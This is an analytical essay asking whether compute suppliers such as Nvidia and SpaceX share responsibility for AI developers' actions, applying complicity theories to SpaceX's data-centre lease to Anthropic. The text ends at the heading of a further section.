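# The "selling shovels" argument: are chip and computing suppliers responsible for what AI developers do?

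## The argument and its premises

The "selling shovels" argument is that a company selling general tools to an AI developer bears little responsibility for what the developer does with them. The tools are chips and rented data-centre capacity, which provide the computing power ("compute") needed to train and run AI models. Some suppliers publicly object to the aims of the companies they serve but serve them anyway, and this argument is the usual defence of doing both. Opponents reply that compute is scarce and has few sellers, so the sellers help decide how fast AI develops, who develops it and for what purpose.

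### From investment maxim to claim about blame

The image comes from the nineteenth-century gold rushes. In 1876 a London magazine told the story of Walter Powell, a Melbourne shopkeeper who kept his shop while others left the city for the Australian goldfields, sold shovels and pickaxes at a premium, and grew rich. O'Toole (2021), in *When everybody is digging for gold*, found many such stories but no proverb until a century later. In 1977 a Florida newspaper quoted a seller of do-it-yourself divorce kits who likened his trade to selling picks and shovels at a gold rush. In 1981 an investment manager said that when everyone else was digging, his firm liked to invest in the pick-and-shovel business. The saying is often attributed to Mark Twain, apparently wrongly.

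As a maxim for investors, the saying is about risk. The people who supplied the prospectors made money whether or not their customers found gold, as Sketchplanations' *Gold rush?* puts it. The claim about responsibility extends this reasoning to blame. If a supplier's income does not depend on what the miners find, perhaps the supplier is not responsible for how they dig.

*Nvidia just forecast $1 trillion in AI demand*, a Fortune article of 17 March (Goldman, 2026), is an example of the second use of the image. Goldman asked why critics of AI attack the heads of the companies that build the models and mostly spare Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. She answered that suppliers of "picks and shovels" rarely attract as much scrutiny as the miners. The public blamed oil companies rather than the makers of drilling equipment, and railway barons rather than the steel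 mills that sold them rails. Nvidia, she wrote, still enjoys "the traditional insulation of a picks-and-shovels supplier", though she expected that insulation to weaken as the company sells whole computing systems. Goldman was describing whom the public blames, and the "selling shovels" argument adds the claim that the public is right to blame developers rather than their suppliers.

Several companies stand between the design of an AI chip and its use. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom usually own no factories. A manufacturer, most often Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), produces the chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds and memory from three other makers. Data-centre owners such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud install thousands of chips and rent out the capacity. The developers come last in the chain. OpenAI and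 Anthropic are called frontier developers because they build the most capable models of the day. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one company "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's work on AI. They stress that many firms hold several places in the chain at once. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out and builds its own models.

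### Five premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. The product is general-purpose: it has many uses, and the seller did not make it for any one of them.
2. What the buyer does with it is the buyer's own choice.
3. If this seller refused, another would supply the same thing.
4. The seller cannot know the buyer's aims, or is not entitled to judge them.
5. Where sales or uses need limits, the law should set them.

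It is easy to argue that compute is general-purpose. Chatbots, office software, school applications and military systems all run on Nvidia hardware, as Goldman notes, and the same data centres may also handle file storage and video streaming. A tailored product, by contrast, is one the seller has adapted to a particular buyer's purpose. Much of the public dispute over chips is about whether they are more like shovels, which have many innocent uses, or nuclear weapons, which have none. Choosing one of these comparisons already settles a good part of the dispute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* reports. Huang has called it stupid to compare Nvidia's processors with atomic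 bombs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

The premise about choice is that the developer makes the decisions after the sale, including what to train, what safeguards to add, whom to serve and when to stop. People ordinarily hold adults responsible for such decisions and do not blame whoever sold them the equipment.

Replaceability is the degree to which another seller would supply the same thing, and it affects what a refusal to sell would achieve. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names AMD as Nvidia's main rival in the open market for AI chips and lists the processors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design for their own services. If one of these companies can fully replace the seller, refusing a developer only loses the seller a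 customer. But the substitute may arrive late, cost more or work less well, so replaceability comes in degrees and a refusal can still have some effect.

The fourth premise combines a claim about what the seller can know with a claim about what it is entitled to decide. Software engineers build large systems from standard components so that nobody has to understand the whole. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus argue that this habit makes engineers less inclined to feel responsible, because it breaks up the knowledge they would need. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists dispersed responsibility among the ways in which AI supply chains do harm. Both works treat the ignorance as a defect of the chain, but a defender of the seller can accept the same description and conclude that people should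 not be held responsible for what they had no way of knowing. The claim about entitlement holds even if the seller knows everything, because a company that refused every customer whose aims it disliked would have an unelected veto over other people's research.

That worry is a reason to look to the law. A legislature has a standing that a sales department lacks, and it can bind all sellers at once, so that a buyer refused by one seller cannot go to another. This approach depends heavily on whether legislators have considered the matter. Attard-Frost and Widder (2023), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, observed that the AI laws then before the European Union and Canada placed no requirements on the hardware used to develop and run AI systems. Export controls, which forbid sales to certain countries or buyers or require a license for them, are the main case in which a state has regulated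 chip sellers directly.

Some of the premises can hold when others fail. A supplier that knows exactly what its customer intends can still say that a rival would have taken the order, and one without rivals can still say that it sold a general tool and didn't know what the customer would do with it. The argument concludes only that the seller bears little responsibility, so it may still bear some.

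### The counterargument: scarce compute and few sellers

The opposing case begins with scarcity. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step of AI production is, using the index that American competition authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers, scaled so that a lone seller scores 10,000. The authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The developers themselves fall below that line, with an index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. Most of the steps that supply them look different:

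| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |

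Concentration alone does not prove that a supplier has power over its customers, since a firm can hold a large market share and still fear rivals. Akimitsu answers that developers have no substitute for any of these steps. This answer is stronger for chips than for data centres, where the concentration index is moderate. The data-centre figure is also only a proxy, because it counts revenue rather than installed computing capacity.

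Akimitsu also asks how a seller can exert power over a buyer. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. For gallium, θ is close to zero because a chip contains very little of it, so a price rise would hardly affect a chip maker, although losing the supply would do enormous harm. Finished chips, by contrast, are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). By the same formula, a chip seller can put pressure on a developer by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell.

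According to the counterargument, this scarcity gives suppliers influence over the pace and direction of AI development. Pace is how fast AI capability grows. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used to train models has doubled roughly every six months in the era of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, so whoever decides how many chips come to market, and when, influences the pace. Direction is who builds AI and for what. When there are too few chips, somebody has to decide who gets them first, and no way of deciding is neutral. Marciniak argues that control of the infrastructure can influence which firms enter the market, which research questions anyone can pursue, and on what terms universities and governments get access, though he adds that smaller models, lower running costs, rented capacity and models that anyone may download have lowered the barriers somewhat.

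*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the same facts to propose monitoring chip production, arguing that the supply chain is narrow enough to watch and hard to copy in secret. *Nvidia doesn’t just sell shovels*, a forum post whose author rates it barely above a shower thought, reverses the usual analogy by arguing that if everyone has gold in the back garden and knows how to dig, the shovel makers hold the power. A commenter objected that the large developers were already designing their own chips.

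This side also has a historical shovel seller, Samuel Brannan, who opened a store at Sutter's Fort in California in 1847, a few months before rumours of gold nearby. According to PBS's *Samuel Brannan*, he went to see for himself, brought some gold back to San Francisco in a bottle and shouted the news in the street. By the middle of June three-quarters of the town's men had left for the mines, and his store came to sell as much as $5,000 of goods a day. American Heritage treats the shouting as folklore and says he more likely showed the gold to small groups on corners and in saloons, but agrees that he had stocked up on mining supplies before the boats arrived. Brannan never dug for gold himself, but he did much to determine how many other people did and how soon.

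In its strongest form, the counterargument requires only that the seller's decisions make a difference and that the seller can see that they do, whether or not the seller approves of what the developer does. The two sides can agree about every fact in the table and still disagree about whether responsibility belongs only to the person who chooses the final act or also to anyone whose help that person could not easily do without.

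### Contribution, complicity and intention

Philosophers distinguish contribution from complicity, which people often confuse in everyday talk. Contribution means helping to cause what someone else does. Complicity means being morally or legally responsible for helping someone else do wrong. Every supplier of compute contributes to what its customers build, but whether it is complicit depends on whether the customer does wrong and on what the supplier knew and chose.

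Lepora and Goodin (2013) give the fullest account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise*. Chiara Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book is mainly about aid agencies whose food keeps a warlord's men alive along with the refugees. *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of the book, treats complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and fully responsible. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly past, are less than complicit.

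A person crosses the threshold when three conditions are met: the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, the person knows that the act contributes, and the person knows that what it contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge for both kinds of knowledge. Lepora and Goodin explain it as ignorance of something that a person could and should have found out.

The conditions do not include sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, which makes the account controversial. To intend a harm is to act in order to bring it about, or to choose it as a means. To foresee a harm is to expect it to result from what one does, without aiming at it. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a person who signs a cheque knowing that the recipient will use the money to buy weapons and kill people. The signer intends to sign and foresees the killing, which they consider enough for complicity.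 Others require more, such as the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who ties complicity to an intention to take part in a joint action. When the American Law Institute drafted its Model Penal Code, it regarded it as an open question whether an accomplice must have the crime as a purpose or need only know of it.

Compute suppliers want revenue and seldom want the harm a customer might do, so a test of purpose would clear nearly all of them. A test of knowledge would clear only those who did not know about the harm and had no duty to find out.

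Conduct that crosses the threshold may still be defensible. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the account to doctors in commercial fertility clinics. It stresses that complicity is always blameworthy *pro tanto*, meaning as far as it goes, but that other considerations can outweigh this. Complicity creates a duty to challenge the practice, reduce one's own part in it, or at least admit that part openly and justify it.

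### How Lepora and Goodin grade complicity

Above the threshold, blame varies with four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the relation as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

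The formula shows which factors can cancel others, though nobody has units for any of them. If responsibility is zero, so is blame, however great the damage. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame. Blame can still be positive when there is no shared purpose.

Suppose a locksmith cuts a key for a man, knowing that he plans to use it to burgle a flat. Her responsibility depends on whether she acts freely, whether she knows that the key will help him, and whether she knows that he is planning a burglary. All three conditions hold here. If the man had convinced her that the key was for his own front door, the third would not, unless she should have asked for proof.

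How much she contributes is more complicated, and Lepora and Goodin break it into several parts, of which the most important is centrality. Her centrality is the proportion of the ways the burglary might happen, weighted by probability, in which her act is necessary. If the burglar could get in with her key, with a key from the shop across the road, through a window, or with a crowbar, and each is equally likely, her centrality is one quarter. If the other shop closes and the landlord bars the window and reinforces the door, it rises towards one, and her act becomes essential. The probabilities are those at the moment of the act, so a back-up assassin still contributes even if the first assassin's shot kills, because the first gun might have jammed.

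Proximity is the number of steps and free decisions that remain between the help and the wrong. The burglar still has to choose a night, go in and take something, and he may lose his nerve. Irreversibility depends on whether the helper can undo what she has done. A locksmith can ask for a rented drill back but cannot recall a key she has sold. Timing also matters, because help or approval given after one burglary can encourage the next.

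The remaining parts concern the plan. A locksmith who advises the burglar on which flat has the weakest door helps to make the plan, while one who only cuts the keys he orders goes along with a plan he has made. She may also be more or less responsive, for instance by changing her work as his plan changes. Whether she shares his purpose is a separate question. She does if she wants the flat emptied, but not if she wants only her usual fee.

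Four of the five premises of the "selling shovels" argument have a counterpart in this scheme. The premise that another seller would step in is about centrality, the premise that the buyer chooses is about proximity, and the premise that the seller cannot know is about responsibility. The premise that the product is general-purpose bears on the seller's part in the plan, and two of Reagle's examples show how much that part can matter. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses of it, whereas consultants who adapt and install a biometric database so that a regime can track innocent people are principals in the wrong. The premise about law has no counterpart because the scheme concerns where the line falls, not who should draw it.

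### What "disputed goals" covers

A supplier can be complicit only if the developer does something wrong. A supplier that disputes a developer's goals may mean any of three things, and each bears differently on whether that condition is met.

A supplier may think the developer's aim is itself wrong. If a company regards AI weapons as immoral but rents computers to a developer that builds them, it believes it is helping to do wrong. Every factor in the scheme then applies directly, and the company's public objection is evidence that it knew.

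Critics may instead think the aim is too dangerous. Someone can believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be good to have, but that the present attempts to build it are reckless. The harm is then a possibility that the developer neither wants nor expects. Lepora and Goodin judge acts by what people could reasonably have expected at the time, so their calculation can include a risk and its probability. But the parties usually disagree about that probability, and about how large a risk one may impose on others for the sake of a benefit. A developer that sincerely believes the danger is low will deny that there is any wrong for its suppliers to share in.

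A supplier may also merely disagree with a developer's opinions. In May 2025, Nvidia publicly accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" after Anthropic claimed that smugglers were taking chips into China in prosthetic baby bumps (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). The dispute was about facts and trade policy. A chip company needs no special excuse for selling to a critic of the trade policy it favors, just as a printer doesn't become an accomplice by printing a pamphlet he thinks is foolish.

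## SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic

SpaceX's lease of computers to Anthropic tests the premise that a buyer's aims are the buyer's own business. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, publicly condemned Anthropic three months before the lease and claimed a right to judge its conduct afterwards. SpaceX, best known for rockets and satellites, has also competed with Anthropic since February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok is a rival to Anthropic's Claude.

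### From the February post to the November interview

On 12 February Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. Musk replied on his social network X that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men", called this "misanthropic and evil" and told the company to fix it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. He was complaining about bias in a product and did not object to Anthropic building very capable AI, which his own company was also trying to do.

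By early May, Musk had changed his tone. He wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to understand how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the posts. NDTV also quotes him as saying that nobody had set off his "evil detector". On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Musk's company had built to train Grok. The site offered more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

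Musk said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make their AI good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to reclaim the compute if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This is conditional supply, meaning the seller says it will stop supplying a buyer who does certain things. Jensen Huang has made a similar promise on Nvidia's behalf about unsafe developers.

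Musk's later statements were less stern. In late May he described the deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computers back. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports. In July he admitted he had been wrong about Anthropic's prospects and wrote that he would never cut it off "in a way that hurt them badly, even as a competitor", according to IBTimes UK's *'SpaceX Will Be Worth More Than the Rest of Earth'*.

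Musk returned to the condition on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. At the New York Times DealBook Summit, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him why he was renting computers to a company he had called a threat to Western civilisation. Musk answered that the staff he had met before the deal seemed principled and "like good people". He would obviously end the contracts, he said, if he felt that Anthropic was doing "something really terrible for the world", Asianet Newsable reports.

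### The terms in the filings

Companies must describe their business to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before they can sell shares to the American public, and SpaceX and Anthropic both did so in 2026. On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and that either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

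The two companies then amended the deal several times. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June with the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October:

| Term | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
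| Earliest date for giving notice | after three months | January 2027 and March 2027, under separate agreements |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected to receive the full capacity in December. The $120.5 billion is a maximum, and SpaceX would receive much less if either side ended the agreement early.

Musk's harm condition is not known to appear in any published contract or filing. Euronews (2026) reports that it was not in the press release and that nobody has confirmed it is in the contract. The exit terms that Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote from the filings cover only notice periods. SpaceX has not published its agreements, so they may contain a harm clause that outsiders have not seen. When SEC staff asked in May whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreements, its lawyers replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which the company did not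 substantially depend.

If there is no such clause, Musk had less freedom in November than he suggested. He told Sorkin that either party could end these "relatively short term deals". The terms Anthropic published bar both sides from giving notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May. If Anthropic had done something terrible the morning after the interview, the published terms would have given SpaceX no right to withdraw for more than four months. Courts may release a supplier from a contract that would make it help in a crime, but many acts that do terrible harm to the world are legal.

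After those dates, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice for any reason, so a harm clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner.

### Why SpaceX agreed to the lease

Musk says he changed his mind after inspecting Anthropic. His explanation deserves some weight, since he says the meetings came before the lease and he repeated the account six months later. But he inspected the staff and their methods, while his complaint in February had been about Claude's answers. He has not said that he tested the answers again or that Anthropic fixed them. When he admitted in July that he had been "clearly wrong", he was referring to whether Anthropic could win, not whether it was evil.

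Musk respected Anthropic's staff but made light of their fears. In November a user of X suggested that Anthropic might end up building the superintelligence it was afraid of. Musk replied that the most entertaining outcome was the most likely, "especially if ironic", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports. One joke is poor evidence of what he believes, but it does show that someone had raised the possibility with him while he was supplying the computers.

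SpaceX described the deal in its prospectus as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Musk gave a similar explanation in May, saying his engineers had already moved their training to a newer site, Colossus 2. The analyst Antoine Chkaiban, quoted in Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year and said Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips to sit idle.

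Bloomberg later reported a less flattering explanation, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX's engineers had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the site mixed several generations of chips. These problems made it a poor fit for SpaceX, but it may still have suited Anthropic. Both explanations account for the first lease, but neither explains why Anthropic soon also had capacity in Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model. By November, SpaceX was renting out more than spare capacity. Musk was pressing his own AI teams to justify every chip they used, because outside customers paid more than some internal projects earned, according to a New York Times report cited in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

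The analysts whom Roytburg interviewed stressed the role of SpaceX's share offering in the deal. The company had filed confidentially on 1 April, was seeking a valuation of at least $1.75 trillion, and lacked a well-known customer for its data centres. Anthropic became that customer five weeks before SpaceX listed on 12 June. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) put the proceeds at $75 billion. The timing fits the analysts' explanation, but the payments more than doubled after the listing, when SpaceX no longer had an offering to promote.

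Revenue best explains the whole sequence. Chkaiban guessed in May that the deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, but the first disclosed price came to $15 billion. By the third quarter, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Musk may also be sincere about his meetings, which could have removed an objection to a deal he wanted for other reasons. His statement in May that he was then "ok leasing" the site is consistent with this. No public evidence shows whether he would have turned the money down if the meetings had gone badly.

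Under the knowledge test that Lepora and Goodin propose, Musk's change of mind affects whether he was complicit. If he still believed in May that Anthropic was doing evil, then by his own judgment he was knowingly helping it do so. If the meetings honestly persuaded him otherwise, he was not, unless he could and should have found out more. In either case, he cannot claim that Anthropic's aims were not his concern, because he looked into them, announced his conclusion and promised to keep watching.

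### Slowing AI while building data centres

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Musk posted that "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Five weeks later Musk told investors that he would be surprised if SpaceX brought less than 13 gigawatts of compute online by the end of 2027.

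SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, so Musk was forecasting that its capacity would grow more than sevenfold in fifteen months. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* adds that Musk hoped for an extra 20 gigawatts in 2027 but did not expect to get all of it. In November SpaceX announced $74 billion of spending on new campuses in Arizona and Texas. Musk also said that Anthropic's most likely request was for another 10 gigawatts, about 33 times the capacity of the original lease. Neither company has announced such an order.

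These positions need not contradict each other. A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, because rivals would take its place. Amodei's three steps also did not include a limit on data centres. More computers do not automatically mean more powerful models. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic meant to use the first lease mainly for inference, which means running finished models for customers, and Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits straight away. Using the lease for inference still speeds up development indirectly, because inference earns money for new models and the leased computers free other machines to train them.

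The larger difficulty is SpaceX's incentives. If governments or companies agree to slow frontier development, demand for compute may fall, and SpaceX will have built for demand that never came. Both parties have considered this. Musk told Sorkin that Anthropic's worst case was that severe limits on AI would leave it unable to use its capacity. Anthropic can protect itself by giving notice to end the agreement, but SpaceX would still have the buildings. Each gigawatt SpaceX adds increases what it would lose in the slowdown that Musk endorsed.

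### The comparison with competitors' satellites

Musk defended the lease by comparing it to SpaceX's launch business. He wrote in May that SpaceX launches hundreds of satellites for its competitors "with fair terms and pricing" and would treat AI companies the same way. In July he added that Tesla, his car company, had opened its patents and charging stations to rival carmakers.

The analogy to launching competitors' satellites answers the charge that SpaceX might abuse its position against a rival. It does not address the worry that the customer might do harm, because nobody objected to those satellites on moral grounds, and a company that launches a competitor's satellite gives up a commercial advantage at most.

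Some businesses do have a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. English common law required innkeepers and public carriers to accept any traveller who could pay, if they had room and no good reason to refuse. Legislators later imposed similar duties on railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. Such a duty makes most sense where customers have no other supplier and sellers would usually refuse them out of prejudice or rivalry. It also makes sense only if someone other than the seller checks for danger. For example, a railway can responsibly carry everyone's parcels partly because police and customs officers deal with the few that contain bombs.

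Rocket launches have such a check. An American launch company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, which also reviews the satellite unless the government owns it or another federal agency already regulates it. AI had no equivalent at the time of the lease. In November 2026 Democrats in Congress were still planning legislation on independent testing for January 2027, IBTimes UK reports. If a computing supplier is as neutral towards its customers as a launch company, those customers therefore go without the outside check that launch customers get.

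Scarcity causes a second problem, because a supplier can't have a duty to serve everyone unless it has enough for everyone. SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC that there was a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", and an owner of scarce computers has to choose among customers.

The published prices also do not establish that the terms are equal. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $8,400 per chip. Anthropic's June terms were $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or about $3,800 per chip. Newer chips cost more and Anthropic's were a mix of older and newer ones, so the gap is not evidence of unfairness, but outsiders cannot verify Musk's claim from these figures.

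The comparison also conflicts with the harm condition, which Musk announced at the same time. A carrier escapes blame for what it carries because it had no right to refuse. SpaceX claims the right to refuse customers it judges to be harming humanity, and it selects customers who take "the right steps", so Musk can't use the carrier's excuse unless he gives up that discretion.

### Kutz on people who help without sharing the aim

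Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) offers SpaceX a different defence. It starts with harms that many people cause together. More than a thousand Allied aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed home. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, no airman would be accountable for the city's burning.

Kutz bases accountability on participation instead. People who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own share changed the outcome. They need only intend to do their part in the joint act, even if they don't want the result. A navigator who thinks a bombing raid is pointless but flies it under orders still intends to guide the bombers to the target city, so he participates.

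A facilitator knowingly makes someone else's act easier without intending to take part in it. Kutz treats facilitators as a problem for his theory because it relies on that intention. They may still be accountable, but on more ordinary grounds: the harm or risk their own conduct adds, and the attitude it shows towards the victims. He also holds that the appropriate response depends on who is responding, so a victim may have reason to resent a facilitator whom a court has no reason to punish.

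Someone who helps with a crime only for the money can still be more than a facilitator. A getaway driver may care only about his fee, but he plans his evening around the robbery, and his job is to wait outside the bank. A petrol-station attendant who overhears the plan and fills the same car also helps the robbers, but she is only a facilitator. She sells them petrol as she would to anyone, and her plans for the evening don't depend on the robbery.

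Judging by the filings alone, SpaceX resembles the attendant. Anthropic pays it a monthly fee that does not depend on how good or bad Claude turns out to be, so SpaceX would get everything it bargained for even if Claude failed, as long as the rent was paid. SpaceX's prospectus lists Anthropic among its main competitors, and Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, according to Tesla Mag. The relationship could change. A supplier that designs a new campus around one developer's next model comes closer to helping build that model, and Anthropic has already expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit with SpaceX.

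Whether SpaceX is a participant or a facilitator affects the weight of the claim that another seller would have stepped in. For a participant in Kutz's sense, that is no defence, just as it is no defence for the navigator that the air force had others. For a facilitator it matters a good deal, because a facilitator's accountability rests largely on what its own act adds. SpaceX's reply to the SEC weakens this defence, because the shortage that would let it "easily" find other customers for its computers also makes it hard for Anthropic to find other computers. SpaceX probably did add something, at least by letting Anthropic serve more users sooner.

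Musk says that he rents to companies that are trying to make AI good for humanity. On Kutz's account, that makes the lease sound like his part in a common project. A supplier that never asked about Anthropic's aims would look more like a mere facilitator and would be less responsible. It seems perverse that asking should increase a supplier's responsibility. Lepora and Goodin avoid much of this problem because their test of knowledge also covers a supplier that should have asked.

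### When a condition is credible

A supplier worried about a customer can refuse to supply it, supply it without asking questions, or supply it on a condition. The third option seems best because the customer gets its computing power and the supplier keeps some influence, but it works only if the customer expects the supplier to enforce the condition.

Suppose a developer would gain G from doing what the condition forbids and would lose L if the supply stopped. The supplier notices a breach with probability p and, having noticed, ends the supply with probability q. A developer that cares only about its own gains and losses will comply if

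p × q × L > G

If the supplier notices half of all breaches and acts on one in five of those, the developer has a one in ten chance of losing the computers for any given breach. The threat deters the developer only if that loss would be more than ten times its gain from the breach.

Both sides need to know what counts as a breach, but Musk has given two standards. In May the test was whether the *AI* takes actions that harm humanity, and in November it was whether *Anthropic* is doing something terrible for the world. A model that follows a criminal's instructions might fail the May test while its developer passes the November one. Newswav's *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* observes that the May test has no stated threshold, and the November test has none either. Anthropic could not tell from either test whether it would lose the lease for releasing a more dangerous model with stronger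 safeguards.

It is even harder for SpaceX to observe what Anthropic does with the computing power. The owner of a data centre can measure its tenant's electricity use and network traffic, but can tell little from either about what a model is learning or whom it is helping. Anthropic has good reason to hide the rest from SpaceX, which is a competitor. An outside evaluator could inspect Anthropic's work instead. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access to its internal tools and systems. A contract could make SpaceX's right to withdraw depend on an evaluator's findings, so that SpaceX would not need to see Anthropic's secrets. Nothing published suggests that the contract between SpaceX and Anthropic does this.

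The remaining factor is the supplier's willingness to lose revenue, on which the evidence is mixed. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily redeploy the computers. If so, ending the lease would cost it little. But each month the computers stood idle would cost SpaceX about $3.1 billion at the full rate, while its whole AI division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter. New tenants for a few hundred megawatts may be easy to find in a shortage, but tenants for 10 gigawatts would be harder to find, so SpaceX's willingness to end the lease probably falls as the relationship grows. Suppliers do sometimes carry out such threats, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit, but Anthropic accounts for a third of SpaceX's revenue.

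Musk's reassurances also reduce L. He promised an off-ramp in May, and in July he promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly. The July pledge answered people who feared he would use the lease against a rival, so he may have meant it to cover only commercial motives. If he meant it to cover everything, it removes the threat, because a cut-off that can't hurt Anthropic badly won't deter it. Anthropic also has other suppliers. Its filings list about $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and SpaceX's $120.5 billion is about 13 percent of that figure, so losing SpaceX would slow Anthropic down but not stop it.

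### A competitor's veto

Making the condition more credible would strengthen another objection, which is that Musk himself would presumably decide what harms humanity. Willison pointed this out in May and called it a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk runs a direct competitor. In February he also called the way Claude talked about race and sex evil, so he might one day decide that a chatbot's opinions harm humanity. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had a 20 percent chance of not lasting two years. He was less concerned about the provision than about who was "running the provision", given how often Musk changes his mind.

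A defender of the condition can reply that it gives SpaceX no new power. From early 2027 SpaceX may end the deal on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so it has a veto anyway, and Musk has at least told Anthropic one thing that would make him use it. This reply would succeed if the condition replaced the general right to leave, but SpaceX has both. It might want its computers back for Grok, or want a better price, and outsiders could not tell whether a notice that cited harm had a commercial purpose.

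The objection therefore applies mainly to vague conditions that a rival enforces at its own discretion. A contract could specify the forbidden conduct, let an independent evaluator decide whether it had occurred, and otherwise bind the supplier for the full term. SpaceX would give up the flexibility it asked for in May, and Anthropic would accept the decisions of an evaluator it did not control. The evaluator would still lack a legislature's authority, and the terms would bind only the companies that signed. But Anthropic would know in advance what conduct would end its access to the computers, and SpaceX could not use harm to humanity as a pretext for taking back its chips.

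## Nvidia and the American AI laboratories

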